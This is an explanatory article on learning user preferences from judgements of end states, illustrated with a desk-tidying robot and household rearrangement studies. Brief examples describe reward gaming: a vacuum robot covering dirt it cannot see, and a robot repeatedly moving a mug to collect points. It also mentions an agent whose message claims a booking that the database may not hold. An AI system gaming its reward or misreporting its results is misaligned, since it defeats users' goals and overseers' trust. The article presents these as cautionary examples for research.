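# Learning what a user wants from judgements of end states

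## What it means to judge an end state

An end-state judgement is a person's assessment of the state of things after a task, such as whether a desk is tidy or which of two desks is better. An AI system can collect these judgements and infer from them what the person wants. The person does not have to show how to do the task, and the system has to find its own way to a result the person would approve of.

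The method belongs to preference-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can, and somebody normally has to write the scoring rule by hand. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists problems that tend to arise with handwritten rules. Small changes in the numbers can produce very different behaviour, and a system may collect the score without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that scores when all the dirt is gone, but detects dirt only through its camera, may cover the dirt up. In preference-based methods, people compare things instead of writing a scoring rule.

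### A desk with eight states

A state describes the world at one moment. For a robot that tidies a desk, a state could consist of three yes/no facts: papers stacked, mug on coaster, laptop closed. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, in that order, then 000 is a desk with scattered papers, a mug on the bare wood and an open laptop, and 111 is the desk with all three put right. Three yes/no facts give eight possible states.

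An action is something the robot can do in a state. Here each action changes one fact. The robot can stack or scatter the papers, put the mug on its coaster or lift it off, and close or open the laptop. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, for example 000 → 100 → 110 → 111 when the robot deals with the papers, then the mug, then the laptop. The end state is the last state in the trajectory, here 111. The robot can do these three tasks in six orders, so six three-step trajectories lead from 000 to the same end state.

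To choose actions sensibly, the robot needs a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For an ideal robot, each prediction is certain, so putting the mug on its coaster in state 100 always leads to state 110. A real gripper sometimes misses, so the model has to give probabilities, such as 95% for 110 and 5% for staying at 100.

States, actions and these probabilities are the core of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The usual version also has a reward, a number that the learner receives at each step. Wirth and colleagues describe a variant without a reward, in which the learner sees only which of two trajectories an expert preferred. They model the expert's answers with a probability distribution because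 people make mistakes.

The choice of description limits what the robot can learn. The three facts don't include whether the top sheet has a coffee ring, so a stained desk and a clean one count as the same state. The robot therefore can't learn to keep coffee off the papers, however many judgements of the eight states it receives.

### The same wish, taught in four ways

Suppose the user wants 111 and, if they can't have all of it, cares most about the papers. They could communicate this in at least four ways.

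| Way of teaching | What happens at the desk | What the robot receives |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The user guides the robot's arm through the tidying | A full trajectory: 000 → 100 → 110 → 111 |
| Comparing trajectories | The user watches two films of the robot at work and picks one | "Film A is better than film B" |
| Comparing actions | The robot stops at 100 and asks whether to see to the mug or the laptop next | "In 100, see to the mug" |
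| Judging end states | The user looks at two finished desks, 110 and 011, and picks one | "110 is better than 011" |

The demonstration seems the most informative of these, since it records a choice at every step, but the robot still has to work out which choices reflect what the user wants. The user may have moved the papers first because papers matter most, or because they were nearest. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. The demonstration may also be poor. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) points out that people's demonstrations to robots are often well short of optimal, because remote control is awkward, robots have many joints and people have limited attention. Bıyık's alternative is to ask for comparisons, though he acknowledges that each answer carries only a little information.

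What a judgement reveals about the reward depends on what the options have in common. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less in line with the reward they have in mind. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration has every trajectory the person could have produced. The paper's example is a small grid world in which a robot walks to a goal and may cross a rug. If a person compares two routes that both end at the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, their answer rules out the reward functions on which crossing the rug is good, but it leaves open whether reaching the goal is good. A demonstration also shows whether reaching the goal is good, because the person could have chosen a route that never gets there.

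The same reasoning applies to the desk. A user's choice between two films that both end at 111, one with a noisy robot and one with a quiet robot, can show how the user likes the tidying done, but not which desk the user wants. To learn that, we can ask the user to compare two finished desks. A user who picks 110 over 011 cares more about stacked papers than a closed laptop when the mug is on its coaster. That choice doesn't show what the user thinks about noise, speed or the order of the work.

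Leaving those things out has a practical benefit because there are fewer end states than trajectories to compare. The robot can make any of three changes at each step, so from 000 it can produce 27 three-step trajectories and 729 six-step ones. However long the robot works, the desk ends in one of eight states, which form only 28 pairs.

### What each kind of preference asks of the user

In their survey, Wirth and colleagues sort the comparisons in the literature into action, state and trajectory preferences. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, an earlier paper from automated planning, makes the same division. Its example of an action preference is a car-sick traveller who would rather walk than drive whenever walking is possible. Walking and driving reach the same place, so a question about the destination would never reveal this preference.

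An action preference is a judgement that one action is better than another in the same state. It is easy for the algorithm to use, because it only has to take the preferred action, but hard for the expert to give. Whether the robot should see to the mug or the laptop next depends on what it will do afterwards, so the expert has to know the expected long-term outcome of each action, as Wirth and colleagues note. If the expert judges only the immediate effect, the answers are difficult to combine, because each one applies to a single state and nobody has specified how to trade one state off against another.

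With a state preference, the expert compares two states and can ignore the actions available in them. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that state preferences give more information than action preferences and demand less of the expert. This is plausible, but it is a stronger claim than in the earlier survey, where Wirth and colleagues called state preferences "slightly less demanding" and added that the expert still has to estimate how things will go on from each state. Both surveys base their rankings on the structure of the question, not on measurements of how long people take or how often they err. Both also describe trajectory preferences as easy for the expert, who can look at a complete run and its result. Wirth and colleagues call them "arguably the least demanding" of all. Their drawback is that the algorithm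 has to work out which moments in a run led to the expert's judgement.

End states are states, but they mostly avoid the main difficulty with state preferences because no further actions follow them. When an expert compares 100 and 010 halfway through the job, the two are equally good if the robot will finish tidying from either, but if it is likely to get stuck in one of them, the expert needs to know that. When 100 and 010 are finished desks, a user who cares most about papers can easily pick 100.

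End-state judgements also avoid a second problem. Wirth and colleagues say that when preferences are about the immediate worth of a state, it is unclear whether one visit to an excellent state is better than several visits to a fairly good one. This question doesn't arise with end states, because each run has exactly one. In this respect, an end-state judgement is like a trajectory preference from someone who watches only the last frame. The result is still easy to judge, and the algorithm no longer has to infer which frame mattered. The expert still has to look ahead somewhat, because the world keeps changing after the robot stops. For example, closing the laptop may interrupt a running backup.

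### Utility and reward

A machine can use judgements of end states once it can turn them into numbers. A utility function gives each end state a number, with higher numbers for states the user prefers. For the desk, one utility function gives 4 points for stacked papers, 2 for the mug on its coaster and 1 for the closed laptop. State 111 therefore scores 7, 110 scores 6, 011 scores 3 and 000 scores 0.

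A reward function gives a number at every step, and the learner adds these up over the trajectory:

$$r(s_0,a_0)+r(s_1,a_1)+\dots+r(s_{n-1},a_{n-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the robot takes in that state. Many versions also shrink later terms by a discount factor, so earlier rewards count for more.

The difference matters when the designer chooses the numbers slightly carelessly. Suppose the robot earns 1 point each time it puts something right. A robot that tidies the desk and stops earns 3 points. A robot that spends nine steps repeatedly putting the mug on its coaster and lifting it off earns 5, and leaves the papers all over the desk. The utility function above avoids this problem because it gives the second robot's desk, 010, a 2 however many times the robot moved the mug, though a designer could still assign the wrong number to an end state.

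Any utility function over end states can be written as a reward function that is zero until the last step and then equals the utility of the final state. But some reward functions can't be written as utility functions over end states. For example, a reward function that penalizes every noisy movement can give different totals to two trajectories with the same end state, which a function of the end state alone can't do. A preference about how the robot reached a state, and not only about the state itself, is path-dependent.

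Researchers do not use the words "utility" and "reward" consistently. Wirth and colleagues assign utility to a whole trajectory, $U(\tau)$, often as a sum over its steps. They say "utility" mainly because the estimate may change as the learner updates its model of the expert's preferences, whereas a reward function is fixed. Utility over end states is the special case in which $U(\tau)$ depends only on the last state of $\tau$.

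### Who does what

The user judges which end states are good, and the machine works out how to reach them. This division of labour suits what each of them knows. Most people can recognise a tidy desk but don't know which way a robot's elbow should turn to produce one. The robot can compute that movement, but it can't work out from the mechanics of its arm whether this user wants the laptop closed.

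Robots already do the machine's half of this on real tables. In *Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, Kee, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to rate a table's tidiness from 0 to 1 based on a picture. Their planner uses this score as its utility function and searches for pick-and-place moves that raise it, without being given a target arrangement. It succeeded in 88.5% of simulated trials and 85% of real-robot trials, in settings that included office desks.

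That system doesn't account for the user, though. The researchers built tidy scenes by hand in a simulator, scattered the objects one at a time, and labelled each picture by how far the scattering had gone. In a sequence of five pictures, the labels are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A misplaced mug therefore lowers the score as much as a misplaced sheaf of papers, whatever the desk's owner thinks. The score measures general tidiness, which only partly matches what people prefer. *TidyFlow* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own six-part tidiness score with people's rankings and found a Spearman correlation of 0.55, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

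People also differ from one another. In *My House, My Rules* (2021), a network learns a user's tidying preferences from scenes the user has arranged, such as an office desk. One of the simpler methods tested against it copied the arrangement of another user picked at random. This did moderately well, and did best when the two users had similar tastes. It would be of little help to a user with unusual habits, who has the most to gain from being asked about their preferences.

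Users can judge an end state only if there is a way to show it to them. This is easy for a desk, even when the arrangement does not exist yet. Kee and colleagues make pictures of possible next states by cutting each object out of the photograph and moving it, and a user could judge such a picture as readily as a real desk. It is much less clear how to show someone the end state of a reorganised filing system or a year's investments.

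The user also has to be able to tell what the end state is from what they are shown. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's 2026 guide to testing AI systems that carry out tasks with software, defines the outcome of a trial as the final state of the environment and distinguishes it from the transcript of what the system did and wrote. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, so a user who judges only the message has not judged the end state. Similarly, a photograph of the desk from above cannot show whether the closed laptop has shut down or is still running.

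Finally, the machine has to be able to plan. Wirth and colleagues observe that preferences over states do not by themselves determine what to do, though this is easy to derive if the machine can predict how actions change states. A robot that has learned that 111 is best cannot act on that preference if it cannot predict what its gripper will do to a mug. These predictions need not be perfect. The cut-and-moved photographs of Kee and colleagues can differ from how the table looks after a real grasp, and real robots still had an 85% success rate using them. But the robot took a new photograph after each move and replanned from it, which gave it a chance to detect wrong predictions.

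## How preferences over states are written down

A robot can store preferences over eight possible desks as a list of eight utilities. Each further yes/no feature doubles the length of the list, so ten features give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. Hardly any user would judge them all, so designers write preferences down in a shorter form. Every shorter form rules out some preferences, and the robot can't learn those however many questions the user answers.

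### Goal conditions

The simplest form is a list of facts that must be true at the end. Goals work this way in classical planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions. Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick give the standard definition in *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*: a plan is a solution if every goal is among the facts that hold in its final state. If the goals are stacked papers and a mug on its coaster, desks 110 and 111 pass and the other six fail. There is little to learn, since the user only has to say whether each feature must be true, must be false or doesn't matter. Ten features take ten answers.

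A goal condition doesn't rank the failures. If someone has taken the coaster away, the robot can't reach 110 or 111, and it has no reason to stack the papers either, because 100 fails just as 000 does. Lists of facts also can't capture alternatives. Three features allow $3^3 = 27$ goal conditions, but there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to sort eight desks into acceptable and unacceptable ones. "The papers are stacked or the laptop is closed" is one of the 229 that no list of facts expresses. (A goal classifier, which a designer trains on users' success labels, doesn't have this limit.)

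To get a ranking, Lindsay and colleagues assign points to each goal, so a plan that misses one goal still gets points for the others.

### Additive utilities

In an additive utility, each feature contributes its own points, and the utility of a state is the sum:

$$u(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ in state $x$. For a yes/no feature, the designer can set the points for "no" to zero, which leaves one weight per feature. With ten such features, ten weights give a utility to all 1,024 states. The desk utility with 4 points for the papers, 2 for the mug and 1 for the laptop is additive. It includes trade-offs that a goal condition lacks, such as ranking stacked papers alone (4) above the mug and the laptop together (3).

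Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, call additive models the most widely used in practice. They say these models assume that a user is indifferent between any two gambles that give each feature, taken individually, the same chances. One such pair is a coin toss between 000 and 110 and a coin toss between 100 and 010. In both, the papers have a 50% chance of being stacked and the mug has a 50% chance of being on its coaster.

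Many people would care whether they got a coin toss between 000 and 110 or one between 100 and 010. Suppose a user gives 0 points to 000, 3 to 010, 4 to 100 and 5 to 110, because a half-tidy desk is nearly as good as a tidy one. The first toss is then worth 2.5 points on average and the second 3.5. Additive weights of 4 and 2 rank the four desks correctly but value both tosses at 3. This error matters only when the robot can't be sure what its actions will lead to, for example because its gripper sometimes misses.

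Other preferences cannot be captured by an additive utility, even if it only has to rank the states. Suppose the user wants the mug on its coaster only if papers are out. While the papers are out, a wet mug could stain them, so 010 is better than 000. Once they are stacked, the user would rather put the coaster away, so 100 is better than 110. Let $w$ be the weight of the mug. In each comparison the papers and the laptop are the same on both sides, so their points cancel. Preferring 010 to 000 requires $w>0$, and preferring 100 to 110 requires $w<0$, so no weight works. A learner that receives both answers equally often will probably settle on a weight near zero, and will treat the user as indifferent to the mug even though they have firm views about it.

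### Generalised additive independence

Generalised additive independence (GAI) solves this by letting small groups of features earn points together:

$$u(x)=u_1(x_{I_1})+\dots+u_m(x_{I_m})$$

Each $I_j$ is a group of features, and $x_{I_j}$ is the group's combination of values in state $x$. Groups may overlap. For the coaster user, the papers and the mug form a group with its own table of points, and a closed laptop adds 1 point separately.

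| Papers | Mug | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Off the coaster | 0 |
| Scattered | On the coaster | 3 |
| Stacked | On the coaster | 5 |
| Stacked | Off the coaster | 6 |

If ten features fall into five groups of two, each group has four combinations, so the designer needs $5\times4=20$ table entries. Setting one entry per table to zero, as with the additive weights, leaves 15 numbers to learn, five more than an additive utility needs and far fewer than the 1,024 in the full list. Putting all ten features in a single group gives the full list again.

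Grouping features can greatly reduce the number of parameters needed. Braziunas and Boutilier describe a car-rental problem with 26 features and $6.1\times10^{10}$ possible configurations. They divide the features into 13 groups of at most five, which lets them specify the utility of every configuration with 378 parameters. Their other test problem, a database of 186 apartments, needs 156 parameters, only 30 fewer than a list with one utility per apartment.

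A GAI table can also include facts about the user. In the city tours of Lindsay and colleagues, a visit to the pub is worth 40 points to a user who likes social activities and 20 to one who doesn't. The value of the museum may depend on whether the tour also includes the art gallery, since the two are similar.

Overlapping groups make the numbers harder to interpret. Suppose one table covers papers and mug, and another covers mug and laptop. The designer can add 5 points to every entry with the mug on its coaster in one table and subtract 5 from every such entry in the other without changing any desk's total. A single entry therefore has no meaning by itself, and the designer can't sensibly ask a user for it. Braziunas and Boutilier avoid this problem by defining each number with the neighbouring features held at fixed reference values. However, they take the groups as given, and the choice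 of groups matters a lot. A designer who pairs the mug with the laptop and leaves the papers on their own still can't represent the coaster user.

### Rankings with all else equal

Many users would struggle to put numbers on their preferences. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, needs only rankings. In *CP-nets*, which first appeared in 2004, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) borrow an example from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table beats a square one that is otherwise much the same, not that any round table beats any square one. CP-nets consist of statements of this kind.

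For each feature, the user names the other features that affect their preference about it, and gives a ranking for each combination of those. The coaster user gives four rankings:

- papers: stacked over scattered
- mug, if the papers are scattered: on the coaster over off it
- mug, if the papers are stacked: off the coaster over on it
- laptop: closed over open

If the laptop stays open, these rankings order the four remaining desks from best to worst: 100, 110, 010, 000. The user never said that papers matter more than the mug, yet the worse desk with stacked papers ranks above the better desk with scattered ones. Boutilier and colleagues find the same effect, which they call somewhat surprising, in a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. Getting the wrong soup is worse than getting the wrong wine, because the preference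 about wine depends on the soup.

A CP-net records no trade-offs between features that don't depend on each other. Take a user who wants the papers stacked, the mug on its coaster and the laptop closed, each regardless of the others. These three preferences determine which of two desks is better only when one desk is at least as good on every feature, which is true of 19 of the 28 pairs. The other nine are undetermined, including 110 against 011, so a CP-net can't record that this user cares more about the papers than about the laptop. With ten independent features, only about 11% of pairs are determined. CP-nets can represent the coaster preference, which an additive utility can't, but they lack an additive utility's trade-offs, so neither is strictly more expressive than the other.

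A program can find the best state in a CP-net quickly by going through the features in order and giving each one its preferred value, given the values already chosen for the features it depends on. Comparing two particular states is harder. To show that one is better, the program has to find a chain of single-feature improvements from the worse state to the better one. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete for some kinds of network, so known methods can take exponentially long. This is a drawback for a robot that can't reach the best state and has to choose among the rest.

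Indifference can also make a CP-net inconsistent. Suppose the coaster user says that they don't care about the papers as such. Then 010 is better than 000, which is as good as 100, which is better than 110, which is as good as 010, so 010 would have to be better than itself. The claim of indifference is wrong, because this user does prefer the papers stacked when the mug is off its coaster. One remedy is to merge papers and mug into a single feature with four values, much like the GAI table.

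### Learned scores

A designer can also train a neural network to compute a score from a picture of the scene or from a scene graph. The graph's nodes are objects and surfaces, and a link means that an object is on a surface. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) compares the two inputs. Image-based systems can predict exact coordinates, while graph-based systems mostly choose among predefined surfaces but handle unfamiliar objects better.

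*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) uses vectors (lists of numbers) instead of weights and tables. Its model learns a vector for each object and each surface, using a few of one user's arrangements. It represents a shelf by adding the shelf's vector, the average vector of the objects already there and a weighted summary of the whole room. How well a mug fits on the shelf therefore depends on what else is on it, and nobody has to decide in advance which objects interact.

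However, the user can no longer check the result. Someone who sees a weight of 4 for stacked papers can say that it's too high, but they can't correct a vector this way. A flexible network is also built on fewer assumptions than an additive utility, so it generally needs more examples to learn the same preference.

### What works on real shelves

Researchers have tried several of these forms on the problem of putting household objects where a particular person wants them. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) presents an early system that describes an arrangement by which objects share a container. It represents a user's preferences as ratings of pairs of objects, from 0 (keep apart) to 1 (keep together). This is close to a GAI utility with groups of two. The ratings can't express a wish to have the cereal on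 the top shelf, because none of them refers to a particular shelf.

Twenty objects already make 190 pairs, so the system fills in most ratings from other users, as online shops do when they recommend products. It predicts the rating of pair $i$ by user $j$ as

$$\hat r_{ij}=\mu+b_i+b_j+\mathbf{s}_i^{\top}\mathbf{t}_j$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_i$ is how far the pair tends to lie above or below it (salt and pepper rate high, candy and vinegar low), and $b_j$ is the same for the user. The last term matches hidden characteristics of the pair, $\mathbf{s}_i$, with the user's tastes, $\mathbf{t}_j$. The program then divides the objects among the available containers to satisfy the predicted ratings as far as possible. Abdo and colleagues collected preferences from over 1,200 people, about toys in boxes and groceries on shelves. The network in *My House, My Rules* replaced pair ratings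 with a learned vector for each user's tidying style.

Ramachandruni and Chernova tested both approaches against newer ones on PARSEC, their benchmark for personalised arrangement. They hired online workers to arrange objects in a pantry, bathroom cabinet, dresser, fridge or display shelf. Each of the 72 users whose data they kept arranged six sets of objects in one environment, which gave 432 arrangements with 93 kinds of object in 15 environments. The researchers made about 110,000 test problems by removing objects from finished arrangements. In each problem, a method is given a partly filled environment and earlier arrangements by the same user, and has to place the missing objects. Its placement accuracy is the share of missing objects that it puts where the user did.

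| Method | How it holds the user's preferences | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Structured list that allows several places per kind of object | 0.59 |
| APRICOT-NonInteractive | Description in ordinary text | 0.53 |
| TidyBot-Random | Rules drawn from one past arrangement | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | Inferred only from objects already in place | 0.37 |
| Collaborative filtering | Ratings of object pairs | 0.28 |
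| NeatNet (*My House, My Rules*) | Vector for tidying style | 0.28 |

Representation explains only part of the gap between the top and bottom methods. NeatNet has to learn each environment separately, and PARSEC has only about five users per environment. The top three methods use a large language model that already contains a lot of general knowledge about households. That model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Comparing ContextSortLM with APRICOT-NonInteractive isolates the effect of representation better, since both use the same language model and the same kinds of information. The text descriptions tended to overgeneralise, and APRICOT-NonInteractive put too many objects together.

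Placement accuracy also has a weakness, because it counts only the arrangement the user happened to make as correct. When shelves were identical, users cared more about which objects went together than about which shelf they were on. A method that swaps the contents of two such shelves is marked wrong for every object on them, although the user might be just as happy.

Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore also asked 108 other people to judge the results. They studied a user's past arrangements and then said which of four methods' arrangements matched that user's preferences perfectly. With mixed types of surface, they accepted ContextSortLM's arrangement 60.7% of the time and APRICOT-NonInteractive's 7.1%. With identical shelves, they accepted APRICOT-NonInteractive's slightly more often (45.2% to 40.5% for a single column, 43.2% to 37.8% for a grid), although its placement accuracy was lower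 in both cases. With only 36 test arrangements, these small leads may be due to chance, but the two measures clearly don't always rank the methods the same way.

### Four weights for a person

Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, returned to an additive utility and changed the features. They score an arrangement on four constructs:

- spatial practicality: things are where they fit best in the room
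- habitual convenience: frequently used things are easy to reach
- semantic coherence: things that people use together are together
- commonsense appropriateness: things are where most people would expect them

The utility is a weighted sum of the four scores, so each user needs only four weights. It can still represent some interactions between objects, because the score for semantic coherence depends on the distances between pairs of objects. Similarly, an additive utility can express the coaster user's preference if the designer adds the feature "the mug is on its coaster exactly when papers are out", so whether a preference is additive depends on the features.

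To test the constructs, the researchers recruited 63 people online. Each participant arranged objects in a pictured kitchen and living room, once from scratch and once from an existing layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction with the result from 0 to 100 and their agreement with 12 statements, three per construct, such as "I considered how often I use each item when deciding placement." The answers grouped roughly as intended, with four factors explaining 61% of the variance.

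Three constructs predicted satisfaction. A rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction category by 3.10 for semantic coherence, 3.01 for spatial practicality and 1.90 for habitual convenience. The figure for commonsense appropriateness was 1.62, but its 95% interval ran from 0.91 to 2.90, so it may have no effect. The intervals for the top two constructs overlap too much to rank them, although Fashae and colleagues call spatial practicality the strongest predictor. People who were pleased with their arrangement may also have been more inclined to agree that they "had a clear spot in mind for each item".

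People in the study arranged things differently. The researchers measured the overlap between two people's arrangements as the number of shared placements divided by the number of distinct placements in either. The average was 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. With ten objects, two people agreed on average on where to put about five of them in the kitchen and fewer than four in the living room.

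It's less clear that four weights capture these differences. The researchers gave four participants' weights to a planner that searches over possible arrangements, and compared its arrangements with the participants' own. The planner matched 90% and 80% of placements in two kitchens, and 60% and 40% in two living rooms. In both living rooms it put the throw pillow in the decorative bowl. Kitchens are more predictable for everyone, and none of the four cases includes a run with somebody else's weights, so the personal weights may have contributed little.

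### Arrangements and verdicts

Most of these studies use finished arrangements without asking users to judge them. PARSEC records what its 72 users did, and strangers judged the methods' results by guessing what those users wanted. The network in *My House, My Rules* also learns from arrangements that users made. Abdo and colleagues' system can get a pair rating by asking the user or from how the user has already sorted their things, but even a direct answer covers only one pair, not the whole shelf. Fashae and colleagues did ask people to judge end states, both their own arrangements and the existing layouts they were given to rearrange. The researchers used satisfaction ratings to validate the constructs, but took the planner's weights from the agreement statements.

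None of the methods learned its utility from users' verdicts on whole end states. The results show which forms can represent real preferences about objects, but not how many verdicts a robot would need to learn preferences in those forms. An observed arrangement shows one state that the user found acceptable. It doesn't show how much worse the alternatives are, and a set of weights has to specify that.

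### Features the description leaves out

None of these forms can make up for a missing feature, such as the coffee ring that the three desk facts leave out. When the missing feature varies independently of the recorded ones, the user's answers look noisy, because they give different verdicts on desks that the robot can't tell apart. A designer can check for this warning sign by asking about the same described state more than once.

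A missing feature does more harm when it is correlated with a recorded one. Suppose a user gives 4 points for stacked papers and takes off 6 for a coffee ring on the top sheet, which the robot doesn't record, and doesn't otherwise care where the mug is. Of the desks the user rates, 80% of those with the mug off its coaster have a ring, and none of the others do. Desks with the mug on its coaster therefore score $0.8\times6=4.8$ points more on average, and the robot learns a weight of 4.8 for having the mug there. This works well until the user buys a mug that doesn't drip. The robot still prefers scattered papers with the mug on its coaster (4.8) to stacked papers with the mug off it (4), although the user now likes the stacked papers 4 points better.

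Planning can make the problem worse. If the planner subtracts a penalty for each action from the utility of the end state, it will never take an action just to protect something that the utility omits, because that action would add a penalty without raising the utility.

A description of a home can leave out many things that affect what a user wants. *EgoAsk* (2026) lists an object's owner, emotional value and special uses. A record of which object is on which surface contains none of these, so it does not distinguish a guest's mug from one that was a treasured gift. In the study by Fashae and colleagues, between 21% and 32% of the written explanations raised considerations outside the four constructs. The researchers could relate many of these to an existing construct, such as missing hooks to spatial practicality, but aesthetics and the influence of other people did not fit any of the four.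 Another benchmark, *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), has 37 preferences for robots to follow. Some, such as preferring green objects or a double portion, show in the end state if the description includes colour and quantity. Others, such as moving slowly or picking things up by the handle, do not show in any description of the end state.

A description can also omit an option. Collin and Ayub point out that earlier systems assume every object has a place in the available furniture, so they can't represent a user's preference to keep the vacuum cleaner off all the shelves. Their model treats "unplaced" as one more surface. They tested it on artificial users generated by a language model and adjusted how often these users leave objects unplaced. The data therefore can't show how common such preferences are among real people.

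An eleventh feature doubles the number of states to 2,048, but an additive utility needs only one more weight. Noticing that a feature is missing is harder, and Lindsay and colleagues consider the need to identify all features up front the main limitation of GAI. An open question, like those that drew out the remarks about aesthetics, can reveal features that no choice between listed options would. Scores learned from images don't require a list of features, since a coffee ring is visible in the picture, but a network will learn that rings matter only if its training examples include desks with and without them. It also can't learn from a picture that the mug belongs to a guest.

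## How a user's answers become a utility function

A planner needs a utility for every arrangement of the desk that the robot might leave, but the user answers with a yes or no, a number, or a choice between two arrangements. To infer utilities from these answers, the learner needs a model of how people answer, which gives the probability of each possible answer under any candidate utility function. The learner then favours the candidates that make the user's actual answers likely.

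### Five forms of answer

A success label is the user's yes or no answer to whether a desk is tidy. On the simplest reading, the user accepts every desk whose utility reaches a threshold. With the additive desk utility (papers 4, mug 2, laptop 1) and a threshold of 5.5, the user accepts 111 (7 points) and 110 (6 points) and rejects the other six desks. These labels show which desk is better in the 12 of 28 pairs that contain one accepted and one rejected desk. Because a yes means only that a desk is good enough, the labels don't show whether 111 is better than 110, and a robot that learns from them alone has no reason to close the laptop.

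A rating from 1 to 5 works like four thresholds. It separates more desks than a label does, but the steps can be uneven, since going from 4 to 5 may take a much bigger improvement than going from 2 to 3. A learner that uses ratings directly as utilities treats the steps as equal, and treats a 4 on the first desk the same as a 4 on the thirtieth.

In a pairwise comparison, a user says which of two things they prefer, without scoring either. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, say the main attraction is that people often find this far easier than giving calibrated scores. Some methods also record how strong the preference is, such as one described by Abdelkareem and colleagues that accepts any value between 0 and 1 instead of a plain choice.

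A ranking contains many comparisons at once. Ranking three desks settles three pairs, and ranking all eight settles all 28.

The user makes a correction by changing the desk after the robot has finished. If the robot leaves the desk at 100 and the user puts the mug on its coaster, making it 110, the user presumably prefers 110 to 100. The correction also adds an arrangement that the robot might not have shown the user.

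### The Bradley-Terry model

If people never made mistakes, choosing A over B would simply mean that $u(A)>u(B)$. Real users overlook things and change their minds, especially when two desks are about equally good. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by making the probability of choosing A depend on how far ahead A is:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

A lead of 0 gives a state a 50% chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. A user with the desk utility above would pick 110 over 011 about 95% of the time, but 111 over 110 only 73% of the time.

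Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The model is appealing because it's easy to fit, and it now underlies much of the training of language models on human preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that using the model doesn't commit anyone to the view that human values are literally a single number or follow a logistic curve.

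### Updating on one answer

Suppose the robot is considering two hypotheses about desks A and B and thinks them equally likely. On hypothesis 1, A is ahead by 2, so the user would pick A with probability 0.88. On hypothesis 2, A is behind by 1, so the user would pick A with probability 0.27. The user picks A. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it gave to this answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

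$$P(H_1\mid A)=\frac{0.5\times0.88}{0.5\times0.88+0.5\times0.27}\approx0.77$$

If the user sees the same pair again and picks A again, the probability of hypothesis 1 rises to 0.91. If they pick B the second time, it falls to 0.35, which is below its starting value even though the user has now picked each desk once. This is because B was less likely under hypothesis 1, at 0.12, than A was under hypothesis 2.

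### Fitting many answers

A real learner has far more than two candidates. It often looks for the single utility function that makes all the answers together most probable, which is known as maximum likelihood. If a user compares A and B ten times and picks A seven times, the best fit is the lead that gives A a 70% chance, which is $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$. With many pairs, the learner maximises the sum

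$$\sum_k \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a_k)-u(b_k))}}$$

where $a_k$ is the desk the user picked in comparison $k$ and $b_k$ is the other one.

With an additive utility, the term for 110 against 011 depends only on the weight for the papers minus the weight for the laptop. The fit is then an ordinary logistic regression, with the differences between the desks' features as inputs. A neural network that scores pictures can be trained to maximise the same sum, but training may not find the best solution.

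Maximum likelihood has trouble with users who are too consistent. If a user picks 111 every time it appears, raising $u(111)$ always makes their answers more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for a finite estimate when each desk has its own utility, which Ford proved in 1957. The estimate is finite if and only if, for every way of dividing the desks into two groups, some desk in each group has beaten some desk in the other. Designers usually add a penalty on large utilities, or a prior that makes them unlikely. The penalty or prior then determines how far ahead 111 ends up, because the user's answers show only that it's ahead.

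### What comparisons leave undetermined

Perfectly consistent answers reveal at most how the user ranks the end states, and a ranking isn't always enough to choose an action. Suppose the robot has stacked the papers and could stop there, at 100. If it reaches across the desk for the mug, it has a 50% chance of getting to 110 and a 50% chance of sweeping the papers off the pile, which gives 000. If the utilities of 000, 100 and 110 are 0, 4 and 6, reaching is worth 3 on average, so the robot should stop. If the utility of 110 is 9 instead, reaching is worth 4.5, so the robot should try. A user who never errs gives the same answers in both cases. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar choice between a safe and a risky action to prove that noiseless comparisons of outcomes can fail to identify the best action.

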